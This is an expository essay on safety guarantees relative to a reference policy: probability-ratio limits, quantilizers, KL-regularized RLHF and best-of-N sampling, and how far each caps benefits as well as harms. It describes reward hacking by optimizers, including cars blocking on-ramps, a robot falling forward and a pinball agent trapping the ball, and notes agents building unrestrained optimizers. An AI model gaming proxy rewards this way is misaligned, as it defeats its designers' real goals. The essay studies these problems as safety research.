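# Whether guarantees relative to a reference policy must also cap the benefits

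## Reference policies and the guarantees built on them

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a thermostat's policy might be to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and every possible response has some probability. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward.

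Training of this kind can go wrong in ways its designers do not foresee. A common safeguard is to compare the new policy, π, with a reference policy, π0, that people already have some reason to trust, such as a pretrained model, a human demonstrator or last week's version of the same system. The designers require π either to behave much like π0 or to perform at least as well.

Both requirements can limit harm, but a policy that behaves much like its predecessor will also tend to have similar success. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) says that staying close to a familiar policy "limits the upside of RL". *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of the most common way of staying close. Both criticisms are about particular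 methods. Whether a method must lose some benefit, and how much, depends on exactly what it guarantees.

### Why training needs an anchor

The true reward is what people want. Since nobody can write that down in full, training uses a proxy reward, a measured score that approximates it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy is their average speed. In ordinary driving, the two rise and fall together. But when the researchers optimized average speed alone, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so that highway traffic ran freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The reference policy, a common model of human driving, had a true reward of about −2,280, while the optimized policy had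 one of about −57,380.

Nobody could have found this fault by checking the proxy against ordinary traffic, because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. Learned rewards have the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of texts written by the original language model, then trained the language model on that reward with a penalty for drifting away from the original. The penalty was partly meant to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was still valid. In some tasks the labelers judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes the reference policy as carrying fluency, instruction-following and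 information about which responses are reasonable.

Unlike a newly optimized policy, the reference also has a track record. Cohen and colleagues require only that people can trust it to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that it be excellent or trustworthy in general. If a human operator has worked for years with few disasters, a new policy that stays close enough to the operator's behaviour should also have few, whatever is wrong with the proxy and even if the designers do not know it has a fault.

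### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The simplest measure is the probability ratio π(a)/π0(a), which is how many times as likely an action a is under the new policy as under the reference. C is the largest value of this ratio. Suppose there are two possible actions, one routine and one unusual. The reference takes the routine action 99% of the time and the unusual action 1% of the time, while the new policy takes them 90% and 10% of the time. The ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, for the routine action and 0.10/0.01, or 10, for the unusual one, so C = 10.

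KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) takes an average where C takes a maximum. It is the mean, over the new policy's actions, of the natural logarithm of the probability ratio, and its unit is the nat:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π0(a)] = 0.90 × ln 0.909 + 0.10 × ln 10 ≈ 0.144 nats.

Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence in terms of an observer who is trying to tell which of the two policies is choosing the actions. If it is in fact π, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for π that the observer can expect to gain by watching. A single decision gives little evidence here, but a hundred separate decisions of the same kind give about 14 nats.

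The order of the policies matters, since swapping them in this example gives 0.071 nats. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the original order as the most common one for a penalty. That order gives a large figure when the new policy often does things that the reference rarely does.

The maximum can be very large while the average stays small. If the reference instead takes the unusual action once in a million times and the new policy takes it once in a hundred, C is 10,000, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.082 nats, less than in the previous example. A limit on KL can therefore allow a very rare action to become thousands of times more likely, as long as it stays fairly rare, whereas a limit on C directly caps how much more likely any action can become. Both measures are infinite if the reference never takes an action and the new policy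 sometimes does, so any finite limit on either one rules out actions the reference never takes. This is why Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation, which measures differences in probability instead of ratios.

A limit on C applies to outcomes as well as actions. If no complete course of action is more than ten times likelier under π than under the reference policy π0, then no accident is more than ten times likelier in the same conditions. Suppose the reference policy has run 10,000 times without an accident. At 95% confidence, that record is consistent with an accident rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, so it guarantees only that the new policy's rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The same limit applies to beneficial outcomes, so a rare discovery or cure can also be at most ten times likelier under π.

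### Closeness and performance as separate promises

A proximity guarantee follows from behaving similarly to the reference policy, and it holds regardless of what anyone values. A performance floor guarantees a score at least as good as the reference policy's, or nearly so, on a stated measure.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) defines two ways a policy can relate to a baseline. A policy improves on the baseline if its expected value is at least the baseline's in every state. A policy is constrained to the baseline if, in every state, the differences between its action probabilities and the baseline's, each weighted by an error term, add up to no more than a chosen amount. The first definition puts no limit on how far behaviour can change, while the second limits the change without requiring it to be for the better.

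A hospital that replaces a retiring surgeon faces the same choice. It can tell her successor to choose each operation in each kind of case about as often as she did, or only to match her survival rate. Suppose 2% of patients die with the standard operation and 1% with a newer technique, which she used on one patient in a hundred. If the successor may use any technique at most twice as often as she did, he can use the new one on two patients in a hundred, saving one more life per 10,000 patients than she did. If he only has to match her survival rate, he can use it on everyone and save 99 more.

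The instruction to follow her practice protects everything about her work, including things the hospital never thought to record, such as pain or the number of repeat operations. The hospital can also check that he follows it by watching him work. The survival target protects only survival, and someone has to establish that the new technique meets it before he uses the technique widely. That takes a great many patients because deaths are so rare.

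Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy falls below the reference policy's true reward, since the designer might then have done better to keep the reference. A mediocre driving policy would not count if it still beat the human driving used as the reference.

The two promises often work together, with closeness as the means and a floor as the end. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a result of this kind. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the reference, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations there. The gain in true reward is then at least

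(1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of a probability ratio under the new policy, minus one. The ratio is how often the new policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there, divided by how often the reference policy does. χ² rises much faster than KL when these ratios are large. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives a training objective from a similar bound.

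In this role, closeness restricts less as the proxy gets better, and at r = 1 the penalty disappears. But r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which nobody can measure directly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any policy will clear the bar. Simulations by Laidlaw and colleagues show that results can vary widely. In the traffic task, the policy with this penalty achieved about 84% of the improvement over the reference that came from training on the true reward. In a simulation of pandemic policy, it achieved about 11%. Part of that shortfall must come from the proxy, which left out the political cost of some decisions, so the shortfall can't all be attributed to staying close to the reference.

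### Four families of methods

KL-regularized RLHF is the most familiar use of a reference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on a reward fitted to people's preferences, and the regularized form subtracts a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the reference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used a model already trained on written demonstrations as the reference and included the penalty to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. Lambert, in a revision of September 2026, reports that most RLHF still works this way, with an instruction-tuned model or an earlier checkpoint as the reference. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty because their runs are longer and their rewards, such as checked answers to mathematics problems, are harder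 to exploit. The reward achievable at a given KL divergence depends on the tail of the reward, meaning how quickly extreme values become improbable. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that when the tail is light, the gain in reward grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence.

Imitation-anchored agents pursue a goal while staying close to a reference policy, which is a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. Cohen and colleagues base their argument on the difference between the model and the person. A careful predictor with limited data has to assign some probability to actions the person would never take, and an optimizer can seek those actions out.

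Conservative offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions, without trying new ones. Its reference is the policy that produced the records, called the behavior policy or baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the obstacle here is poor coverage, meaning that the data include too few of the actions a better policy would take, whereas in their own setting the reward is wrong. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes an algorithm that copies the baseline's probabilities for any action that appears in the data fewer than a set number of times in a given situation, and optimizes the rest. With high probability, the resulting policy performs at worst slightly below the baseline. *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general principle of searching only among policies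 whose improvement over the baseline can be safely estimated from the data.

Trust-region methods use the policy before each update as the reference, so the reference changes as training proceeds. They limit how much each update changes the policy, but not how much the policy changes in total. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) traces guaranteed step-by-step improvement to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002. It adds that TRPO, an efficient later algorithm in this line, "cannot be considered safe", and that the widely used PPO is a further approximation. The reference can also be an older checkpoint. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) studies language-model agents whose tasks last minutes, so the data always come from a somewhat older checkpoint, and uses that checkpoint as the anchor.

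### What it means for a promise to cap the benefit

The question has the same form for all four families. Given a guarantee that limits harm, how much good can the best policy that satisfies it do, compared with the best policy under no guarantee? The guarantee may cover every possible kind of harm, as a proximity guarantee does, or one stated measure, as a floor does. If the best policy that satisfies the guarantee does less good than the best unrestricted policy, the guarantee caps the benefit. A stated cap is tight if some policy that satisfies the guarantee reaches it, and loose if the real limit is well below it.

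How much a cap matters depends on how often the reference policy already succeeds. If the reference solves a problem half the time, a cap of C = 2 allows a policy that always solves it. If the reference solves it once in a million attempts, even a cap of C = 1,000 allows at most one success in a thousand.

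## Why a guarantee against every harm also caps every benefit

A limit on the probability ratio caps benefits as well as harms. A short proof shows that any guarantee that keeps every possible harm within a fixed multiple of the harm under the reference policy is itself such a limit, so no guarantee can cover every possible harm and leave the benefits uncapped.

### From every harm to every action

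A cost function, c, gives each action a harm of zero or more. Suppose the designers cannot list all the harms they want to avoid, so they ask for a guarantee that holds for every cost function at once: the new policy's expected cost must be at most C times the reference policy's.

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ C × Σ π0(a) c(a), for every c ≥ 0

One possible cost function gives a harm of 1 to a single action, a*, and zero to all the others. Every other term then disappears from both sums, which leaves π(a*) ≤ C × π0(a*). Since a* can be any action, no action can be more than C times as likely under the new policy as under the reference. The guarantee therefore rules out any action the reference never takes.

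Now let b be a benefit function, which gives each action a benefit of zero or more. Multiplying π(a) ≤ C × π0(a) by b(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ π(a) b(a) ≤ C × Σ π0(a) b(a).

This is the original guarantee with a benefit in place of a harm. The algebra works for any quantity that is never negative, whether people want more of it or less. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011) contains the same one-line step, applied to the probabilities of a computation's results.

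Benefits cannot be negative here, so a score that can fall below zero has to be measured from its lowest possible value. If scores start at −5 and the reference averages 1, the reference is 6 above the minimum. With C = 2, the new policy can average at most 12 above the minimum, which is a score of 7. An "action" must also mean a whole course of action, because limiting the ratio to 10 at each of two successive steps would allow a ratio of 100 for the pair.

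The cap limits only increases, so the new policy could stop acting and lose all of the reference's benefits without breaking the guarantee. Differential privacy, a standard for computing with personal data, makes a similar promise in both directions. It requires that changing one person's record in a database change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (2010) explains that the person's chance of being denied health insurance, for example, rises by no more than that factor. The promise holds for whatever the person values, even if nobody knows what that is. Since either version of the database can serve as the reference, the person's expected benefits can't fall by more than the same factor either. Capping benefits does little harm in privacy, where one person's record is meant to make almost no difference, but it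 is a bigger problem for a new policy, which people train in the hope that it will make a difference.

### The quantilizer

If the probability ratio can be no larger than C, the designers still have to decide which actions to make more likely. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed an agent called the quantilizer. It ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth of what the reference policy would do. Each action in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rest get a probability of zero. If one action straddles the cutoff, the quantilizer takes it just often enough to make the probabilities add up to 1.

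At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the reference. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer, except that it can choose only actions that the reference sometimes takes.

Taylor's guarantee is that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, for any non-negative cost. The multiple is 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, describes an AI system meant to cure cancer that finds it can reduce cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. A quantilizer based on human behaviour would be unlikely to do this, because people would hardly ever choose such a plan. By the same reasoning, it would be unlikely to try a real cure if people would hardly ever think of it.

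The limit also covers delegating to another system. An agent that only has to reach a certain score might do so by building an unrestrained optimizer. If people do that once in a million decisions under the reference policy, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most once in ten thousand. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the systems it builds, or later versions of itself, quantilizers too.

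Taylor also proved that, among all policies that keep every cost within 1/q times the reference's, quantilizers have the highest expected proxy reward. Suppose a policy gives some probability to a low-ranked action while a higher-ranked one is still below its limit. Moving some of that probability to the higher-ranked action raises the expected proxy reward without breaking any limit. The designers can repeat this until the best actions have all reached their limits and no probability remains for the others, which makes the policy a quantilizer.

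Finance has an equivalent result. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5% of days for an investment. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) gives a second definition, as the greatest expected loss from reweighting the outcomes when no weight can grow more than 20-fold (1 divided by 5%). To reach that loss, the reweighting multiplies the weights of the worst 5% of outcomes by 20 and drops the rest. With gains in place of losses, the same reweighting gives a quantilizer. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) states the result for any bounded quantity and any C of at least 1, and treats it as standard.

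A limit of C therefore caps a policy's average on any measure, including the true reward, at exactly the reference's average over its best 1/C of outcomes on that measure. To reach this cap for the true reward, designers would need a ranking of outcomes by true reward, which they don't have.

### A thousand plans

Suppose the reference policy picks one of 1,000 plans, each with equal probability. By the proxy, 900 of them are worth 1, 99 are worth 3, and one is worth 100. The plans may also do harm that the proxy leaves out. Under the reference policy, this hidden harm is 0.2 in expectation, in the same units, but nobody knows which plans cause it.

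| q | Largest ratio, C | Mean proxy value | Most expected harm | Probability of best plan | Value minus most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.297 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 1.097 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.97 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 12.7 | 20 | 0.1 | −7.3 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 1 | −100 |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the best plan and the 99 plans worth 3, so its mean value is (100 + 99 × 3)/100 = 3.97. The simple cap of C times the reference's average allows up to 12.97. This cap is loose because much of the reference's value comes from ordinary plans, which cannot all become ten times as likely at once. The simple cap is exact for the best plan alone, because that plan's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the highest it can go.

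The harm figures are exact too, in that one unlucky case reaches all of them. If all the hidden harm comes from the best plan, that plan must do 200 units of harm, since 0.001 × 200 = 0.2. The quantilizer's expected harm is then 2 if it picks that plan 1% of the time, and 200 if it picks it every time. If all the plans are equally harmful instead, the expected harm is 0.2 whatever q is, and the proxy gives no way to tell which case is true.

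Now suppose the best plan is harmless and really is worth 100. A limit of C = 10 still allows the plan to be used only one time in a hundred. Better knowledge of the plan's value wouldn't help, because the proxy already ranks it first. To use the plan more often, the designers would have to either accept a larger multiple of every possible harm or learn something about the harms and stop requiring the guarantee to cover all of them.

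The last column shows the best balance that each policy can guarantee. It peaks at q = 0.1, but the peak depends on the reference's expected harm. Imitation gives the best guarantee if that harm is above 0.297, and always choosing the top plan does if it is below 0.097. A designer who estimated the harm at 0.09 would therefore set q = 0.001 and expect a balance of at least 10. If the true figure were 0.2, the balance could be as low as −100.

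*Embedded Agency* raises this problem in general terms, as the question of how to estimate the reference policy's expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. It warns that a quantilizer will seem to perform better as it is made more selective, perhaps until it suddenly fails.

For harms that people can record, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, set the limit from data. They run a safe policy and record which actions violate a stated constraint, such as a requirement that cells can produce a designed protein. They then weight each record by how much more likely the action is under a candidate policy than under the safe one, to estimate the candidate's violation rate. Starting from the safe policy, they loosen the limit on the probability ratio as long as the estimated rate for every candidate along the way, with an allowance for the small sample,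 stays within the user's tolerance. In their experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the optimizer wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. The guarantee covers only recorded violations, so the ratio limit is still the only protection against other harms.

### Drawing many samples from a language model

Developers of language models often use a simpler relative of the quantilizer, best-of-N sampling. They draw N responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. A response can be chosen only if it is among the N draws, so its probability is at most N times its probability under the reference model, and C is at most N. For the thousand plans, best-of-10 has a mean value of about 3.27, while a quantilizer with the same limit of 10 averages 3.97, which is consistent with the optimality theorem.

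How large N must be depends on coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-N with a better policy that developers would like to match. If the better policy makes responses up to 500 times as likely as the reference does, best-of-N needs somewhat more than 500 draws to come close to it. But more draws also bring in more responses that the proxy overrates. Huang and colleagues show that this can lower true reward by up to about √(N × ε²), where ε² is the proxy's average squared error on the reference's responses.

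Both effects appeared in a test on grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy at first improved with more draws and then declined, even as the chosen responses scored higher on the proxy. The same study also introduced a method that keeps the ratio below a fixed limit no matter how many responses it draws, and its accuracy did not decline in this way.

A further theorem in the same work applies to any method that starts from a reference model and a proxy of this kind. Let C* be the average probability ratio between the better policy and the reference, taken over the better policy's own responses. Every such method falls short of the better policy by at least ¼√(C* × ε²) on some problem, even though no limit is imposed on the ratio. The shortfall arises because the developers know the proxy's accuracy only on responses that the reference tends to give, and that knowledge is less useful the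 further the better policy is from the reference.

### When the proxy also leaves out benefits

Taylor's guarantee treats whatever the proxy leaves out as a cost. Allowing for hidden benefits changes which policy has the best guarantee. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. He assumes only that the hidden part averages at least −k under the reference, which in his setting consists of human demonstrations. The idea is that a good teacher will demonstrate anything the instructions leave out. Carey calls this a robust reward problem and asks which policy has the best guaranteed true reward. That depends on how good or bad the hidden part could be for any single action.

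Suppose first that the hidden part can be at most c for any action but has no lower limit. Carey, extending Taylor's result, shows that a quantilizer's true reward is then at least

mean proxy reward − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

No other policy with the same largest ratio can guarantee more, so the best guarantee comes from a quantilizer with a suitable q. When c = 0, everything hidden is a harm, and the formula gives the last column of the table above. A single action may be disastrous, as long as the reference policy takes it rarely enough to keep the average above −k.

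Even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. With k = 0.2, c = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the thousand plans give 3.97 − 2 − 0.9 = 1.07, slightly worse than the 1.097 from imitation. This happens because k is a net average. If most plans have a hidden benefit of 0.1, the others could do more harm than the average, and a quantilizer might pick exactly those.

Under the same assumption, a policy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action that the reference never takes. Carey points out that this affects a common way of combining imitation with optimization, in which the agent picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, the reference has zero probability of taking any one exact action. A policy that always chooses one such action therefore has an infinite probability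 ratio to the reference, however closely the action resembles what people do.

If instead the hidden part can be no worse than −c but has no upper limit, a quantilizer is never the best choice. An optimizer is guaranteed at least the highest proxy reward minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the reference's average proxy reward minus k. Carey's proof treats any other policy as a mixture of imitation and something else. That policy's worst-case reward is a weighted average of the imitator's guarantee and a number no higher than the optimizer's guarantee, so it can't exceed the better of the two guarantees. For the thousand plans, always choosing the top plan gives the better guarantee as long as no plan can do more than about 98.9 units of hidden harm. The designers no longer need to stay close to the reference, but they do need to know how bad the worst plan could be.

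When the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference keeps any guarantee. Suppose the reference takes each of two actions half the time, and the new policy takes them 51% and 49% of the time. The first action might do a million units of hidden harm and the second a million units of hidden good. The reference then averages zero, while the new policy averages −20,000. Larger hidden values would make the loss arbitrarily large, and the same is true for any other departure from the reference.

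This result is consistent with Taylor's guarantee, which compares only harms. The guarantee's value depends on how people came to trust the reference. If an operator's record shows that harms are rare when counted on their own, a policy with C = 2 can at most double them. If the record shows only that things have turned out well on balance, large benefits may have been making up for large harms, and the new policy could keep the harms and lose the benefits. MIRI likewise reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

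### Carey's three experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately faulty proxy reward. He ranked recorded human attempts by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. For comparison, he trained one agent to imitate all the attempts and another to maximize the proxy reward by reinforcement learning.

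In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley between two hills and has to reach a finish line as quickly as possible. The proxy rewarded the car for being far to the right, and Carey used 901 attempts. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward. The proxy measured how far the robot leaned forward, and there were 3,835 attempts. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where a player can collect points indefinitely. The 380 attempts for this task came from a public collection of people's Atari games.

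The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in each task, although they had a theoretical guarantee only in Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the reward could not be positive.

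The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. The Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, because the attempts with the most forward lean also tended to be better. Less selective quantilizers brought no substantial improvement. The quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Quantilizing therefore helped most in Hopper, which was not the one task with a guarantee.

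The guarantee limits how much worse the hidden part can get, but it doesn't ensure that the agent does better than imitation. It also assumes that the agent samples exactly from the top of the reference's distribution, whereas Carey's networks had to learn that distribution from examples. At q = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 attempts in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. These small tests give some evidence that quantilizing protects against a bad proxy, but much less that it improves on the people it learns from.

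### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Picking one option from 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Likewise, a quantilizer's choice takes log2(1/q) bits. This figure agrees with the usual measures of distance between policies. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that restricting a distribution to a set of probability q gives a divergence of exactly ln(1/q) nats, whether measured by KL or by the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. For other policies, KL is at most the logarithm of the largest ratio.

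Critics have argued that a quantilizer is therefore just an optimizer with a very short output. Suppose strategies are computer programs and the reference policy writes their bits at random. It then produces any particular n-bit program with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best n-bit program, because that program alone is likely enough to fill the top fraction q. Conversely, an optimizer with about n bits of output can do as well as the quantilizer by giving the position of a good strategy in a fixed, random-looking list, since about one strategy in every 2ⁿ on the list will be good enough. The critics conclude that if a short program can be dangerous, so can a quantilizer.

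The equivalence is correct for a reference that writes random programs, but nobody has a reason to trust such a reference. Suppose instead that the reference is people steering a robot by remote control, who make coffee successfully half the time. With a good proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 always succeeds, and it can do at most four times as much harm as the people do. It uses only two bits of selection, which would not be enough to make coffee from random motor commands, since almost all of them would just make the robot twitch. Both the skill and the safety come from the human operators, and the number of bits measures only how far the quantilizer can depart from them.

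A quantilizer can add little, as measured in bits of choice. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a quantilizer built by sampling from a model of human behaviour and finds that it gains few bits for a large amount of computation. Its safety guarantee also weakens as it becomes more capable. One reply to the post accepts this trade-off but says that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of AI system, not to make models of human behaviour safer. The reply limits this claim to tasks where the human behaviour is in fact safe and light filtering is enough.

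Quantilizers soon become impractical for harder tasks. Suppose one in a million of the research plans people would write leads to a cure. A quantilizer that picks only such plans applies about 20 bits of selection and needs about a million samples to find each one. Its guarantee then limits expected harm only to a million times that of the reference policy.

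## KL penalties and how much reward they allow

A quantilizer limits the largest probability ratio, C, but most RLHF instead penalizes the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio. The KL penalty caps ordinary improvements fairly tightly but lets rare events, harmful or beneficial, become far more common.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let R(y) be the proxy reward of a response y. KL-regularized RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

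Σ π(y) R(y) − β × KL(π‖π0),

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π0(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the reference's average of e^(R/β), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take the logarithm of the formula, which gives R(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

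β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does as well. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers.

Suppose the reference gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time, and B scores one point higher. With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the odds of B relative to A are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and B's probability rises to 65%. With β = 5, it rises only to 23%. Developers can instead set a fixed limit on KL. Mroueh shows that the best policy then has the same form, with β chosen so that the policy's KL equals the limit.

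Reweighting cannot produce new responses, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward. This limit depends on the order of the two policies in the penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) works out the penalty in the reverse order, KL(π0‖π). A policy that moves a fraction q of its probability to responses the reference never gives then incurs a penalty of only −ln(1 − q) nats, or about 0.1 nats for q = 10%. A reversed penalty would therefore let a policy try a new cure, but it would penalize a new kind of harm just as lightly.

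### Harmful responses also remain possible

Since an exponential is never zero, the best policy can still give every response the reference can, including the harmful ones. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that once training has found the best policy, any further reduction in bad outputs must lower the penalized objective.

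Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue more broadly that "support-preserving" methods, which keep every response possible, leave a minimum level of harm even when developers add safety filters. Their first theorem states that if the reference sometimes gives harmful responses, and the new policy's probability ratio is above zero for essentially all of them, then the new policy sometimes gives harmful responses too. This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions and does not limit how rare the harm can become. If a harmful response scores 20 points below an ordinary one, a penalty with β = 0.5 makes it e⁴⁰ (more than 10¹⁷) times rarer relative to that response than it was under the reference.

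The claims about filters rest on proof sketches and an experiment. The researchers let each filter query a language model up to 64 times per prompt and used keywords to decide which outputs were harmful. With one simple filter on the largest model in their main results, the harmful share fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The share was still falling at 64 queries, and keywords can mislabel outputs, so these figures don't show that it has a minimum above zero. The theorem also doesn't apply to quantilizers, which give low-ranked responses a probability of exactly zero.

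### The square-root cap

How much reward a given KL allows depends on how the reference's rewards are spread around their mean, μ. Rewards are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number t,

ln E0[e^(t(R − μ))] ≤ t²σ²/2,

where E0 is the average over the reference's responses. Roughly, this means that extreme rewards are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

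Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof of the cap. It uses the fact that the penalized objective can never exceed β ln Z. With β = 1/t and rewards measured from μ, this becomes

t × gain − KL ≤ ln E0[e^(t(R − μ))] ≤ t²σ²/2,

where the gain is the rise in mean reward over the reference. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2. This holds for every positive t, so the best bound comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2 × KL)/σ:

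gain ≤ √(2σ² × KL).

If the rewards are normally distributed, the exponential reweighting shifts the whole distribution upward without changing its spread, and it reaches this cap exactly. A gain of one standard deviation then requires a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, a gain of two requires 2 nats, and a gain of ten requires 50 nats.

Mroueh emphasizes that no algorithm can exceed the cap, because the cap depends only on the reference's rewards and the KL. If the reference's responses are all about equally good, σ is small and there is little to gain. Designers who want a larger gain can look for a reference with a heavier tail of high rewards, which adds a term proportional to the KL. They can also replace the reference during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), doing so lets improvement continue.

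### How close best-of-N comes to the cap

Best-of-N sampling has a ratio of at most N, but for small N its KL divergence is well below ln N. Let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that score below the chosen one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N × u^(N−1), which is also the probability ratio. The average of ln u under this density is −1/N, so

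KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound on the KL. Mroueh extends the proof to more realistic rewards. The formula is exact when rewards vary continuously and each reward belongs to only one response. If the reference has two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes.

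For N = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, so the square-root cap is about 1.92σ. With normal rewards, the best of 16 draws is on average 1.77σ above the mean, which is 92% of the cap. Other policies with the same KL or the same largest ratio do slightly better:

| Policy | KL (nats) | Largest ratio | Gain with normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 16 | 1.77σ |
| Exponential reweighting | 1.84 | No limit | 1.92σ |
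| Quantilizer with q = 1/16 | 2.77 | 16 | 1.97σ |

Best-of-16 and the exponential reweighting have the same KL and nearly the same gain, but they differ greatly in how much more likely they can make a high-reward response. A response whose reward is five standard deviations above the mean becomes at most 16 times as likely under best-of-16 and about 2,300 times as likely under the exponential reweighting. If such a response scores well because it exploits a fault in the proxy, best-of-16 protects against it much better, and the KL doesn't measure that difference.

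### Rare harms and rare benefits

The square-root bound applies to harms as well as rewards, but it gives little protection against rare ones. For a harm scored between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so the mean harm can rise by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.1 at 0.02 nats. If an accident has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, this bound guarantees only that its probability will rise by no more than ten percentage points.

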